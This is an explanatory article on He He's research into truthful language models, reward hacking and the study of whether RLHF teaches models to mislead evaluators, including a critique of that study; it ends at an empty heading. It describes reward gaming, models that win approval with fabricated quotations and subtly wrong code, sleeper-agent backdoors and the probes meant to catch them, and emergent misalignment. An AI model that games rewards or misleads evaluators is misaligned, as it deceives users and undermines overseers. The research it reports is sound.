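# He He's research on truthful language models and whether RLHF teaches them to mislead

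## Who is He He, and how did her research reach the problem of AI oversight?

He He is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who studies language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of her recent work concerns how people can supervise these models. Developers train them partly on human judgements of their answers, but those judgements are sometimes wrong, so training can favour answers that only look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known paper she has co-authored on the subject, studies this effect. She has also studied how models come to tell truth from falsehood, and what could replace human judgement on tasks that people cannot check. Nearly all of this is joint work, often led by students or other research groups.

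He He earned her PhD at the University of Maryland, was a postdoc at Stanford, and spent a year working on dialogue systems at Amazon Web Services before joining NYU. Her NYU profile page, *He He*, now lists her as an associate professor of computer science and data science, while an older NYU page lists her as an assistant professor. A speaker biography on the conference-video site Underline places her in NYU's Alignment Research Group. Shi Feng, a co-author of the 2024 study, was a postdoc with her and Samuel Bowman at NYU, according to a talk notice from George Mason University (2024).

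### RLHF and its three rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes data on human preferences as a proxy for the missing formula. The procedure starts from a language model that already writes fluent text:

1. People judge a sample of outputs, for example by rating each one or by choosing the better of two.
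2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements.
3. The language model, now called the policy, writes many new outputs. The reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The policy π then maximises the average value of

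$$R(x,y) - \beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)]$$

where x is the prompt, y the output, R the reward model's score and p₀ the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for an output. The oracle reward (R*) measures whether the output is correct, the human reward (R-human) measures whether a human evaluator approves it, and the training reward (R-train) is the score that training optimizes. Suppose a user asks how many people in a long story saw the thief. The right number is three, but the model answers "two" and quotes two genuine passages in support. An evaluator with only a few minutes finds both passages and approves. On a scale from 0 to 1, R* is 0 and R-human is 1. If R-train comes from a reward model that learned from evaluators like this one, it might be 0.9, and training will make such answers more common.

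Reward hacking means raising the training reward without doing the intended task better. Sometimes this happens because the reward model gives high scores to text that any evaluator would reject. In the thief example, the evaluator makes the mistake, so a reward model that predicted evaluators' judgments perfectly would not help.

The second kind of failure matters more as tasks get harder to check. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that it is hard to verify that such a method works, because people struggle to evaluate the tasks it is meant for.

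Researchers can also look for information about truth inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers record the activations h for statements they have labelled true or false, then train a simple classifier called a linear probe on them. They fit weights w and a constant b so that the sign of w·h + b predicts the label. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations carry information that separates true from false. The model may not use that information, however, and Anwar and colleagues warn that some probes may have picked up accidental features of the labelled statements rather than their truth.

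### Shortcuts and unfaithful summaries

He He's earlier work dealt with a related fault in smaller models, which often got the right answer for a bad reason. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard training set of 393,000 pairs, the second sentence usually follows from the first when they share most of their words, so a model can score well by counting shared words. It then fails on pairs such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists", where the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow.

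The best model in the study, RoBERTa-large, scored 89.1% on ordinary test pairs and 77.1% on pairs built to defeat the shortcut. A model without pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of general text) scored 49.9% on the trick pairs, about what guessing would give. The team traced the gain from pretraining to a tiny part of the training set, 727 pairs in which every word of the second sentence appeared in the first but the second did not follow from it. As the researchers removed more of these pairs, most pretrained models fell to near chance on the trick pairs. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. So a model can stop relying on a shortcut if it sees some counterexamples, though how many it needs varies. On a harder test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, no model scored above 43%.

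Checking summaries posed a different problem. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) describes a news story about the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898, and had just died at 117. A model's summary gave March 5, 1898 as the date of her death. The sentence is fluent, and measures based on word overlap score it well because nearly every word comes from the article.

FEQA uses questions to check a summary against its source article. The program hides a phrase in a summary sentence, and a language model turns the sentence into a question whose answer is the hidden phrase. A question-answering model then answers the question from the article alone. For example, if the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid return from injury in a summary, the question becomes who could return along with Reid. The model's answer from the article is Ross Wallace instead of Marney, so FEQA flags an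 error. FEQA's scores correlated with human ratings of faithfulness at 0.32 on one news dataset and 0.26 on another, where summaries rephrase the articles much more. The best word-overlap measure had a correlation of about 0.13 on the first dataset, and no word-overlap measure had a significant correlation on the second.

Those correlations are modest, and Durmus and colleagues advised that people should still make the final evaluation. In their own annotations, however, human judgments were less reliable on the summaries most likely to be wrong. For the strongest summariser, annotators agreed with the majority verdict 95% of the time on the dataset where summaries mostly copy the source, but only 70% of the time on the one where they rephrase it.

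### How a learned reward comes to favour bad text

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, asked what happens when the model with the shortcut is the reward model. ("Reward gaming" is their term for reward hacking of this kind; they wanted to leave out cases where a system tampers with the reward itself.) They describe three ways in which a reward model comes to score bad text highly:

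- Annotators mislabel a whole group of examples in the same way.
- The labels are right, but some irrelevant feature happens to accompany good ratings in the sample.
- The data contain few or no examples of a certain kind of text, so nothing fixes what score it should get.

Their clearest experiment uses Sudoku, because a program can check every answer. The policy is given the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and must fill in the rest. The team trained the reward model on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. They deliberately included 500 invalid grids among those labelled valid, 0.05% of the whole set. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other grid did. This imitates annotators who consistently misjudge one rare type of case.

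The reward model was right 99.3% of the time on held-out data, but when the researchers gave it 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, it classified all of them as valid. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit this flaw. The average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that more than 80% of the grids were valid, but the true share stayed below 15% throughout training. About 85% of the outputs ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct solutions. A policy trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the planted errors, succeeded 74.7% of the time.

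The accuracy figure is misleading because it describes a fixed set of examples, while the policy's outputs shift towards whatever earns reward. A pattern that was extremely rare in the labelled data then becomes the usual output. The set-up was also close to a worst case, because the data contained no correctly labelled invalid grids ending in 7 and therefore lacked the kind of counterexample that had helped the models of Tu and colleagues.

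Real data gave similar results. In a set of expert-annotated translations, 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") carried no error mark. After the team trained a model on a reward learned from those annotations, more than three quarters of the translations they sampled from it contained an ellipsis, and its translation quality on a standard measure was lower than before reinforcement learning. A summariser rewarded for faithfulness wrote summaries of one or two tokens (words or pieces of words) more than 90% of the time, although the shortest summary in the reward model's training data had seven tokens. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues used small models and say their results show that such failures can happen but leave open how easily they arise in practice.

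One remedy is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but it is hard to tune, and in one translation experiment even a strong penalty did not stop the policy from repeating itself. Another remedy is to keep collecting human judgements on the policy's latest outputs. This should work well here, since anyone can see that a two-word summary is useless, but it assumes that the people judging can spot the fault. The paper mentions a discussion in robotics of machines that learn to fool their human evaluators, and adds that the equivalent for text was unclear. The 2024 study looked for that equivalent in language models.

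### A reading test with known answers

An experiment on whether people are fooled needs questions that evaluators cannot easily check but whose answers the experimenters know. These questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) originally built to test comprehension of long texts, at a time when most good models could process only a few hundred words. The dataset has 6,737 questions on stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens.

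The team hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write questions with four options. Every question then went through two checks. In the first, five people saw the question and had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, plus five more seconds to answer. If most of them got it wrong, the question counted as hard, and the writer could earn a bonus. In the second, three or five people answered after reading the whole text without a time limit. The gold answer is the majority vote of these untimed readers and the writer. The team kept a question only if one option won more than half the votes and most readers found the question answerable and unambiguous. 88.4% of questions passed. Pooled votes from new readers later matched the gold answer 93.5% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the best model then available.

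The time limit drew oversight researchers to QuALITY. Someone who has read the story can serve as the expert, someone who has had only minutes with it can serve as the evaluator, and the gold answer can be used to check who was right. Bowman and colleagues (2022) proposed studying oversight on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided people and current AI fail, and time-limited QuALITY was one of their two test cases. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without help. The lecture slides *Scalable Reward Learning* list two later experiments on the same dataset. In one, judges reached 84% accuracy after hearing two people debate the answer, against 74% with a single adviser. In the other, human judges reached 88% when language models debated.

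QuALITY has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, its gold answers are decided by vote, so an evaluator who disagrees with one is occasionally right. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reused 202 of the questions, corrected or deleted some that had annotation errors. Second, most questions may not require reading the whole text. *L-Eval* found that extracted paragraphs were enough to answer most of them, and even for hard questions, QuALITY's untimed readers thought a third or more of the text was necessary only 26.1% of the time. An evaluator who can search the text may therefore be better able to check answers than intended.

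Evaluators who cannot check a model's answer may ask the model to explain it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), by Chen, Zhong and colleagues including He, proposes testing an explanation by its counterfactual simulatability: whether a person who reads it can predict the model's answers to related questions (generality), and whether those predictions are correct (precision). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds a first round in which users predict without the explanation, to measure the explanation's effect. Her *Publications* page also lists work on model reasoning, including a formal analysis of chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) and a 2024 *Nature* paper on Olympiad geometry.

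### Public statements

He He has published little about AI risk in her own voice. Her fullest statement is an undated answer on her Future of Life Institute profile page, *He He*, from her time as an assistant professor. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked why she cares about AI existential safety. She replied that people too often study AI's effects on society only after the fact, and that human wellbeing should be the central aim of design from the start. She thought general AI might require several more paradigm shifts. Her listed research interests included text generation models "(that do not lie)" and systems that avoid catastrophic failure in unfamiliar situations. The institute also lists her in its *AI Existential Safety Community*.

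MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, has a newer page titled *He He*. On it, she offers to supervise projects on reward hacking and on monitoring AI agents with long, complex activity records. An earlier MATS page lists three representative papers: the 2024 RLHF study and two 2025 papers on detecting or measuring reward hacking.

Her name is also on the *Foundational Challenges* agenda, which sets out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions. It warns that annotators' biases can encourage bad behaviour in models trained on their judgements, and that oversight methods with a human judge, such as debate, might have the same problem. But the paper has more than 40 authors and lists her role as advisory, so no particular passage can be attributed to her. Her views on oversight have to be inferred mainly from the papers she has co-authored.

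## Why would a language model tell truth from falsehood at all?

Language models learn by predicting the next word of internet text, which mixes facts with falsehoods without labeling which is which. For example, a public health agency writes that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, while a conspiracy site writes that contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. A model trained on both might repeat whichever claim appeared more often. Yet linear probes can often separate true statements from false ones using only a model's activations. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), which He He co-authored, proposes an explanation.

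Their explanation covers errors that appear in the training data, such as common myths, but not errors that a model invents. They count text as truthful if it agrees with facts that most experts in the field accept.

### From persona to source to text

Every text has a source, such as a newspaper or a conspiracy site, whose beliefs and style shape what it writes. Some sources resemble each other. A truthful persona is a cluster of sources that tend to be truthful and share recognisable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The hypothesis treats training text as the end of a chain:

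$$\lambda_{\text{persona}} \rightarrow \theta_{\text{source}} \rightarrow x$$

Here λ describes the cluster, θ describes one source's beliefs and style, and x is the text. The cluster makes some kinds of source more likely, and the source makes some texts more likely.

A model can predict text better by inferring what kind of source wrote it. If a passage reads like BBC reporting, the next claim probably matches what the BBC and similar outlets would write, even on a subject the passage has not yet covered. The clusters of similar sources matter because no source is right about everything. Without them, nothing would connect an accurate medical page to an accurate history page.

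The hypothesis has two parts:

1. A language model infers from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful cluster is likely to have produced the text, represents this in its activations, and continues the text to match.
2. This is possible only if the truthful sources in the training data really do share features.

### Predicting an answer's truthfulness from the question

Joshi and colleagues looked for evidence of such inference in Alpaca, a small instruction-following model. They used *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories written to draw out popular misconceptions. In the original tests, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

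The team recorded Alpaca's activations as it processed each question, then let it answer. They labelled each answer using GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 finetuned (trained further on a small, chosen dataset) to predict human ratings of truthfulness. They then trained linear probes on half the questions to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, using only its activations from the question, and tested the probes on the other half.

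The best probes, at layer 17, reached a weighted F1 score of about 65%, better than random guessing. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it detects. The weighted version averages the F1 scores for both labels, counting the more common label more.) Scores rose as the probes' input included more of the question. The probes did no better than guessing on the instruction before the question, which was the same every time.

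The answer does not exist yet at that point, so the activations cannot reflect its wording. Joshi and colleagues therefore think the probes probably detected the question's style or a false presupposition in it. For example, "Why do vaccines cause autism?" presupposes a falsehood and resembles text written by people who believe it. The probes did better than guessing in five of the six largest categories, so topic alone does not explain the result.

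Another possible explanation is that the probes detected how likely Alpaca was to know the answer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained question-only probes on trivia, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted whether the models would correctly answer questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but they failed on school mathematics problems. Models that sometimes answered "I don't know" tended to do so on questions with low probe scores, so the signal seems to include confidence. A model can have such a signal without inferring anything about truthful and untruthful sources.

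Simple features of the prompt can also predict success. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe scored an AUC of 0.881 at predicting whether a model's code would pass its tests. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing. Prompt length alone scored 0.657. Joshi and colleagues did not compare their probes with prompt length or wording. Their probes beat guessing even in very early layers, where wording alone might be enough. Their 65% is therefore weak evidence for personas in particular.

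### Finetuning on unrelated facts

The finetuning experiment tests the hypothesis more directly. The researchers trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The fact that blood type has no influence on personality contains no information about weather and climate, so if training on one improves answers about the other, the model must have learned something more general. They also trained a version on false answers, and two control versions on the same amount of ordinary question-answering data from TriviaQA and MS MARCO.

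| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, rated by GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, rated by people | BigBench misconceptions, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The controls did not raise truthfulness, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. Truthfulness also improved in categories the researchers kept out of training, and a quarter of the training data worked as well as all of it. These results fit the idea that finetuning brings out something the model already has.

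The authors also rated the answers themselves, and their ratings were lower throughout. By those ratings, training on true answers added 26 percentage points instead of 35. *TruthfulQA* reports that GPT-judge matched human ratings 90–96% of the time on models outside its training data, but here it rated more answers as true than the human raters did.

The last column gives results on the 83 questions left from another set of misconceptions after the team removed any that resembled TruthfulQA's. Training on true answers added only about five points, and the 95% confidence intervals, each roughly ten points either way, overlap heavily. The fall to 30.7% after training on false answers is much clearer. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that untruthfulness carries over to questions outside TruthfulQA, but little evidence that truthfulness does.

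Patterns in TruthfulQA may explain part of the difference. Joshi and colleagues note that many of its questions contain false presuppositions, so "no" is often the right answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) later described simple rules that could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a reply from the benchmark's creators, introduced a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer of similar format and length.

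Joshi and colleagues had Alpaca write its own answers, so tricks for eliminating options do not affect their scores, but patterns in the wording of the true answers could affect them, because Alpaca trained on those answers. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found such patterns even in the revised version. A classifier that used only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations, separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy. Negation mattered most. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

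The same team built a test in which the false answers carry the cues that usually mark true ones. A Llama-3.2-3B classifier trained on TruthfulQA got only 26.7% of it right, much worse than guessing. Alpaca may likewise have learned to contradict the question more often, which would help a lot on TruthfulQA and less elsewhere. Namjoo and colleagues point out that denial is often the right response to a misconception, so this habit is not simply a trick. But when a benchmark is made up of misconceptions, it is hard to tell whether a model recognises falsehoods or just tends to say no.

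### Arithmetic with two camps

The claim that truthful sources must share features is hard to test on internet text, so Joshi and colleagues made their own training data from arithmetic equations with invented operators. Each operator has a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful source will mostly write "3 op 2 = 5" and an untruthful source will mostly write "3 op 2 = 1". Each equation begins with the name of its source.

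The researchers trained small models from scratch on two kinds of data:

- With a truthful cluster, sources A and B use the true meaning of every operator more than 80% of the time, and C and D use it less than 20% of the time.
- Without one, each source is truthful on its own separate set of operators.

The team then trained probes on half the operators to predict whether the model's next answer would be true, and tested them on the other half. The probes scored higher when the data contained a truthful cluster, with either 8 or 20 operators. Without the cluster, their results varied much more.

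Another experiment tested the model's predictions for an operator that a source had not used in the training data. Three sources used all four operators, while sources D, E, F and G used only three. D was usually wrong on all three, and G was usually right. When the data included a truthful cluster, the model favoured true answers for G on the fourth operator and false ones for D. Without the cluster, it favoured false answers even for G, because the most similar source in the data was wrong about that operator.

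Probes could also recover both possible answers from the model's activations, whichever source the equation named. They recovered the true answer 92–100% of the time and the false one 79–96% of the time, compared with at most 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. So this small model seems to compute both answers and then select one. If larger models do the same, finetuning only has to change which answer they select, which would explain why a few examples have a large effect.

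But the truthful and untruthful camps in the probing data are symmetric. Each is consistent at least 80% of the time, and one meaning counts as "true" only because the researchers labeled it that way. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to separate the two camps, but not that it can learn which one is right. A group of sources that sound authoritative and share the same mistakes would also form a persona. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that some features separate truthful sources from untruthful ones, and that these features might be spurious.

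A later study from NYU and the Flatiron Institute removed the cues of style altogether. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the observation that falsehoods tend to appear together. In a set of annotated news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore predict later claims better if it keeps track of whether earlier ones were true. In their simplified setting, a share ρ of the training examples contain two true claims and the rest contain two random ones. With many possible answers, tracking truth lowers the model's prediction loss on the second claim by

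$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

Small models trained on such data memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but a linear probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500. The larger Llama 3 8B behaved as the theory predicts. It was about 4.5 times less likely to produce the correct word in a factual sentence when the sentences before it were false than when they were true. A truth signal can therefore form without differences in style. In this theory, however, the "true" claim is the one that appears most often in training, so a sufficiently popular myth would count as true.

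In real models, the signal still seems to depend on how a statement looks. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, translated them or rearranged their word order, then trained new probes on the altered text. In all four model families they tested, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary training text. This limits how far a supervisor could rely on probes. In the 2024 study, probes also failed to catch the RLHF-trained model's misleading answers.

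### Narrow training that changes a model's character

Stronger support for the persona idea comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad output makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

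The team then broke the model's activations down into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active. The most influential was one they call the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the finetuned models suppressed them. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

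*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar intervention on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Four unrelated kinds of harmful training data relied on one shared set of directions in the activations, which existed before finetuning. Blocking those directions during finetuning prevented the broad misbehaviour. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic generalise the idea, proposing that training on a response makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. This explains why training on insecure code does much less damage when the prompts ask for insecure code, since writing it on request is no sign of malice. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

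Personas are probably only part of the explanation. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), most of the features that shift furthest in such finetuning concern things like the structure of a conversation, although features for sarcasm and manipulation also rise in every model studied. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that finetuning moves a model from one persona to another and also damages its handling of personas.

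In *Knowingly Wrong*, the work closest to the 2023 finetuning test, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the mathematics answers became more blatantly wrong, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The finetuned models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still assigned higher probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions. As in the arithmetic model, learning to give false answers did not erase the true ones.

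The researchers also taught models single false facts in two ways. The first used training data with instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the second used data describing a world in which it was true. For 11 of 12 facts, the second method caused less misalignment. A persona account could explain this, since the first method trains the model to lie, and liars in the training text often behave badly in other ways. But both kinds of data scored similarly on measures of persona traits such as dishonesty, so those measures could not predict which would do more harm.

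### Knowing when a calculation is right

Personas are less useful for explaining how a model might detect mistakes in its own reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which He also co-authored, studied models that write a long chain of thought and often reach several provisional answers in the process. The team recorded the model's activations at each provisional answer and trained a small classifier on them to predict whether that answer was correct.

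For an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, the probe's AUC was 0.84 on competition-style mathematics problems. It was also well calibrated, so answers it rated 80% likely to be correct were correct about 80% of the time. A probe trained on easier mathematics problems reached 0.80 on the same test but only 0.56 on logic puzzles, compared with 0.67 for a probe trained on such puzzles. The probes seem to detect a signal specific to certain kinds of problems more than a general sense of truth.

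The timing of the probe also seems to matter. Question-only probes failed on mathematics in the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) finds that linear probes applied before the answer become less accurate when a model reasons for longer. Zhang and colleagues read the activations after the model had done some of its reasoning, and even partway through, their probes could give some indication of whether the next answer would be right.

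The models did not fully use this information. When the researchers stopped the model as soon as the probe was at least 85% confident in an answer, it wrote about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. The signal was much weaker in a comparable model that had not been trained on long chains of thought, so such training may strengthen it. Zhang and colleagues do not determine the signal's exact origin.

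## Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

He He, Jiaxin Wen and seven coauthors used human evaluators to test whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, the first author, was at Tsinghua University. They published the study in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

They hypothesize that the policy learns to exploit weaknesses the reward model has picked up from evaluators, such as a liking for confident arguments. R-train should then rise while R* barely moves. R-human should rise too, because real evaluators have similar weaknesses. It might not, though, since the policy never trains on the people who later judge it, and what works on the reward model may not work on them.

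Wen and colleagues call this U-Sophistry, meaning that a model gets better at convincing people of wrong answers although its developers did not intend it. I-Sophistry is misleading behaviour that researchers induce on purpose. Earlier researchers had induced it by instructing a model to deceive people, finetuning one to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, or using a reward designed to be hacked. Wen and colleagues presented their own training as a standard RLHF pipeline, and much of the later dispute is about whether it was.

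### Two tasks and three training rewards

For the first task, the team took questions from QuALITY and reduced the four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of difficult coding exercises. The problems have about 34 tests each on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

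Both starting models had 7 billion parameters. The team finetuned Llama 2 on example arguments and DeepSeek-Coder on reference programs, then applied PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with one of three training rewards:

- **Task-specific reward for question answering.** A reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, which came from an earlier experiment on debate.
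- **General reward for question answering.** A reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers to their own prompts.
- **Programming reward.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. No reward model was involved.

The programming reward imitates what evaluators did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Full correctness correlated less, at 0.49.

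Human evaluators made the final judgements on outputs from before and after RLHF, using 250 questions per dataset. They didn't know which model had written each output, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For programming, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident in it.

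### More approval, more mistakes

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. The team calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

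The increases of 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS in the paper's abstract are in percentage points, from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 29.6% to 47.9%. In relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often in both cases.

The readers were poor judges even before RLHF, with an error rate above 40% when guessing between the two options would give 50%. With the task-specific reward, their error rate rose to 58.5%, worse than guessing. Errors rose much more than approval in that setting while correctness hardly changed, so the readers must have rejected more correct answers as well as accepted more wrong ones.

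Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of readers under the two question-answering rewards and for 90% of programmers, so a few unusually gullible evaluators do not explain the results. The p-values were 0.003 for each question-answering setting but 0.049 for programming, which had only ten evaluators. Evaluators did not try less hard with the RLHF-trained model either. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF-trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540).

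One misleading argument came in response to a question about the possible effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The RLHF-trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would receive more money. It supported this with apparent quotations from the text that named researchers and gave figures for economic gains in Britain, the United States and Australia. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. Even real figures for whole economies would not show that publishers gain. The evaluator nevertheless agreed, citing the "statement and statistics". Before RLHF, the model had defended the same wrong answer with a vague argument and no figures.

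In one programming problem, people queue to buy 25-ruble cinema tickets, and each person has a 25-, 50- or 100-ruble note. The program must decide whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The original model's program checked the notes of the previous two customers even when there were no previous customers, and the evaluator spotted the mistake easily. The RLHF-trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote. In another case, an evaluator was 100% confident in a program that passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

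Wrong programs written after RLHF also had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. That made them harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests.

### A control and a failed probe

To check whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, the team also trained models on the oracle reward. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less. On question answering, this training rewarded only choosing the right option, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators more often said they were unsure. The control, which used 160 of the 250 questions, is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the effect, but it cannot show whether ordinary developers would use rewards with the same flaws.

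The team then tried to detect the behaviour with a probe. Anthropic researchers had developed the method on a "sleeper agent", a model finetuned to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. They recorded the model's activations as it answered yes or no to whether it was a helpful AI, and used the difference between the "yes" and "no" activations to flag bad outputs. The probe reached an AUC of 0.993 on the sleeper agent. On the RLHF-trained model it did little better than guessing, even after the team added a small neural network and searched for the best settings.

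One possible reason is that the sleeper agent switches between two modes, which leaves a clear signal, while the RLHF-trained model may be wrong without internally representing its program as wrong. The result is a good reason not to judge detectors only on planted misbehaviour. It does not show that other probes would fail, such as the code-correctness probe described earlier, which directly predicted whether a different model's programs would pass their tests.

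### The story the reward model never saw

The main challenge to the study came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had planned to build on it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that serious bugs in the training code may explain much of the result. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often standard RLHF has that effect. The first version appeared on 1 December 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often publish, and a later version is in the ICLR 2026 blog track.

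Chandna and colleagues first reran the original code with the general reward and again found that the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The released model from before RLHF already answered B in 88.5% of cases. The models seemed to be guessing.

The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each story, although the stories average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that the shortened stories lacked enough information to settle the questions in 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the options, and the policy's answer and argument. So the policy usually could not find the right answer, and the reward models could not check its answers against the story and were left to reward mainly better-sounding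 arguments.

The challengers then made three changes:

1. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model.
2. They replaced Llama 2, which can read only 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1 8B.
3. They had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt, which now marked whether each quotation matched the story exactly.

Accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to 72% after it, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to about 50%. This is strong evidence that a policy with access to the story can learn to answer correctly under this kind of reward. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong in the original study, because three things changed at once and the marked quotations gave the reward model a new safeguard against fabrication.

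The challengers' follow-up makes the cause less clear. They kept the new model and prompts but again shortened the story given to the policy and gave the reward model no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which fits their explanation. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had already disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the hacking was entirely due to the shortened and missing stories. The new model or the new prompts must have mattered too, but the challengers did not test them separately.

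The challengers' definition is also narrow because it requires accuracy to fall. A policy that earns more reward while its accuracy stays near chance may still be learning to sound right. Only human evaluators could show whether its arguments had become more misleading, and the challengers ran no new human study. They retrained models in only one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward. They acknowledge that their evidence is partial and cite a limited computing budget.

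### Disclosure and the reply

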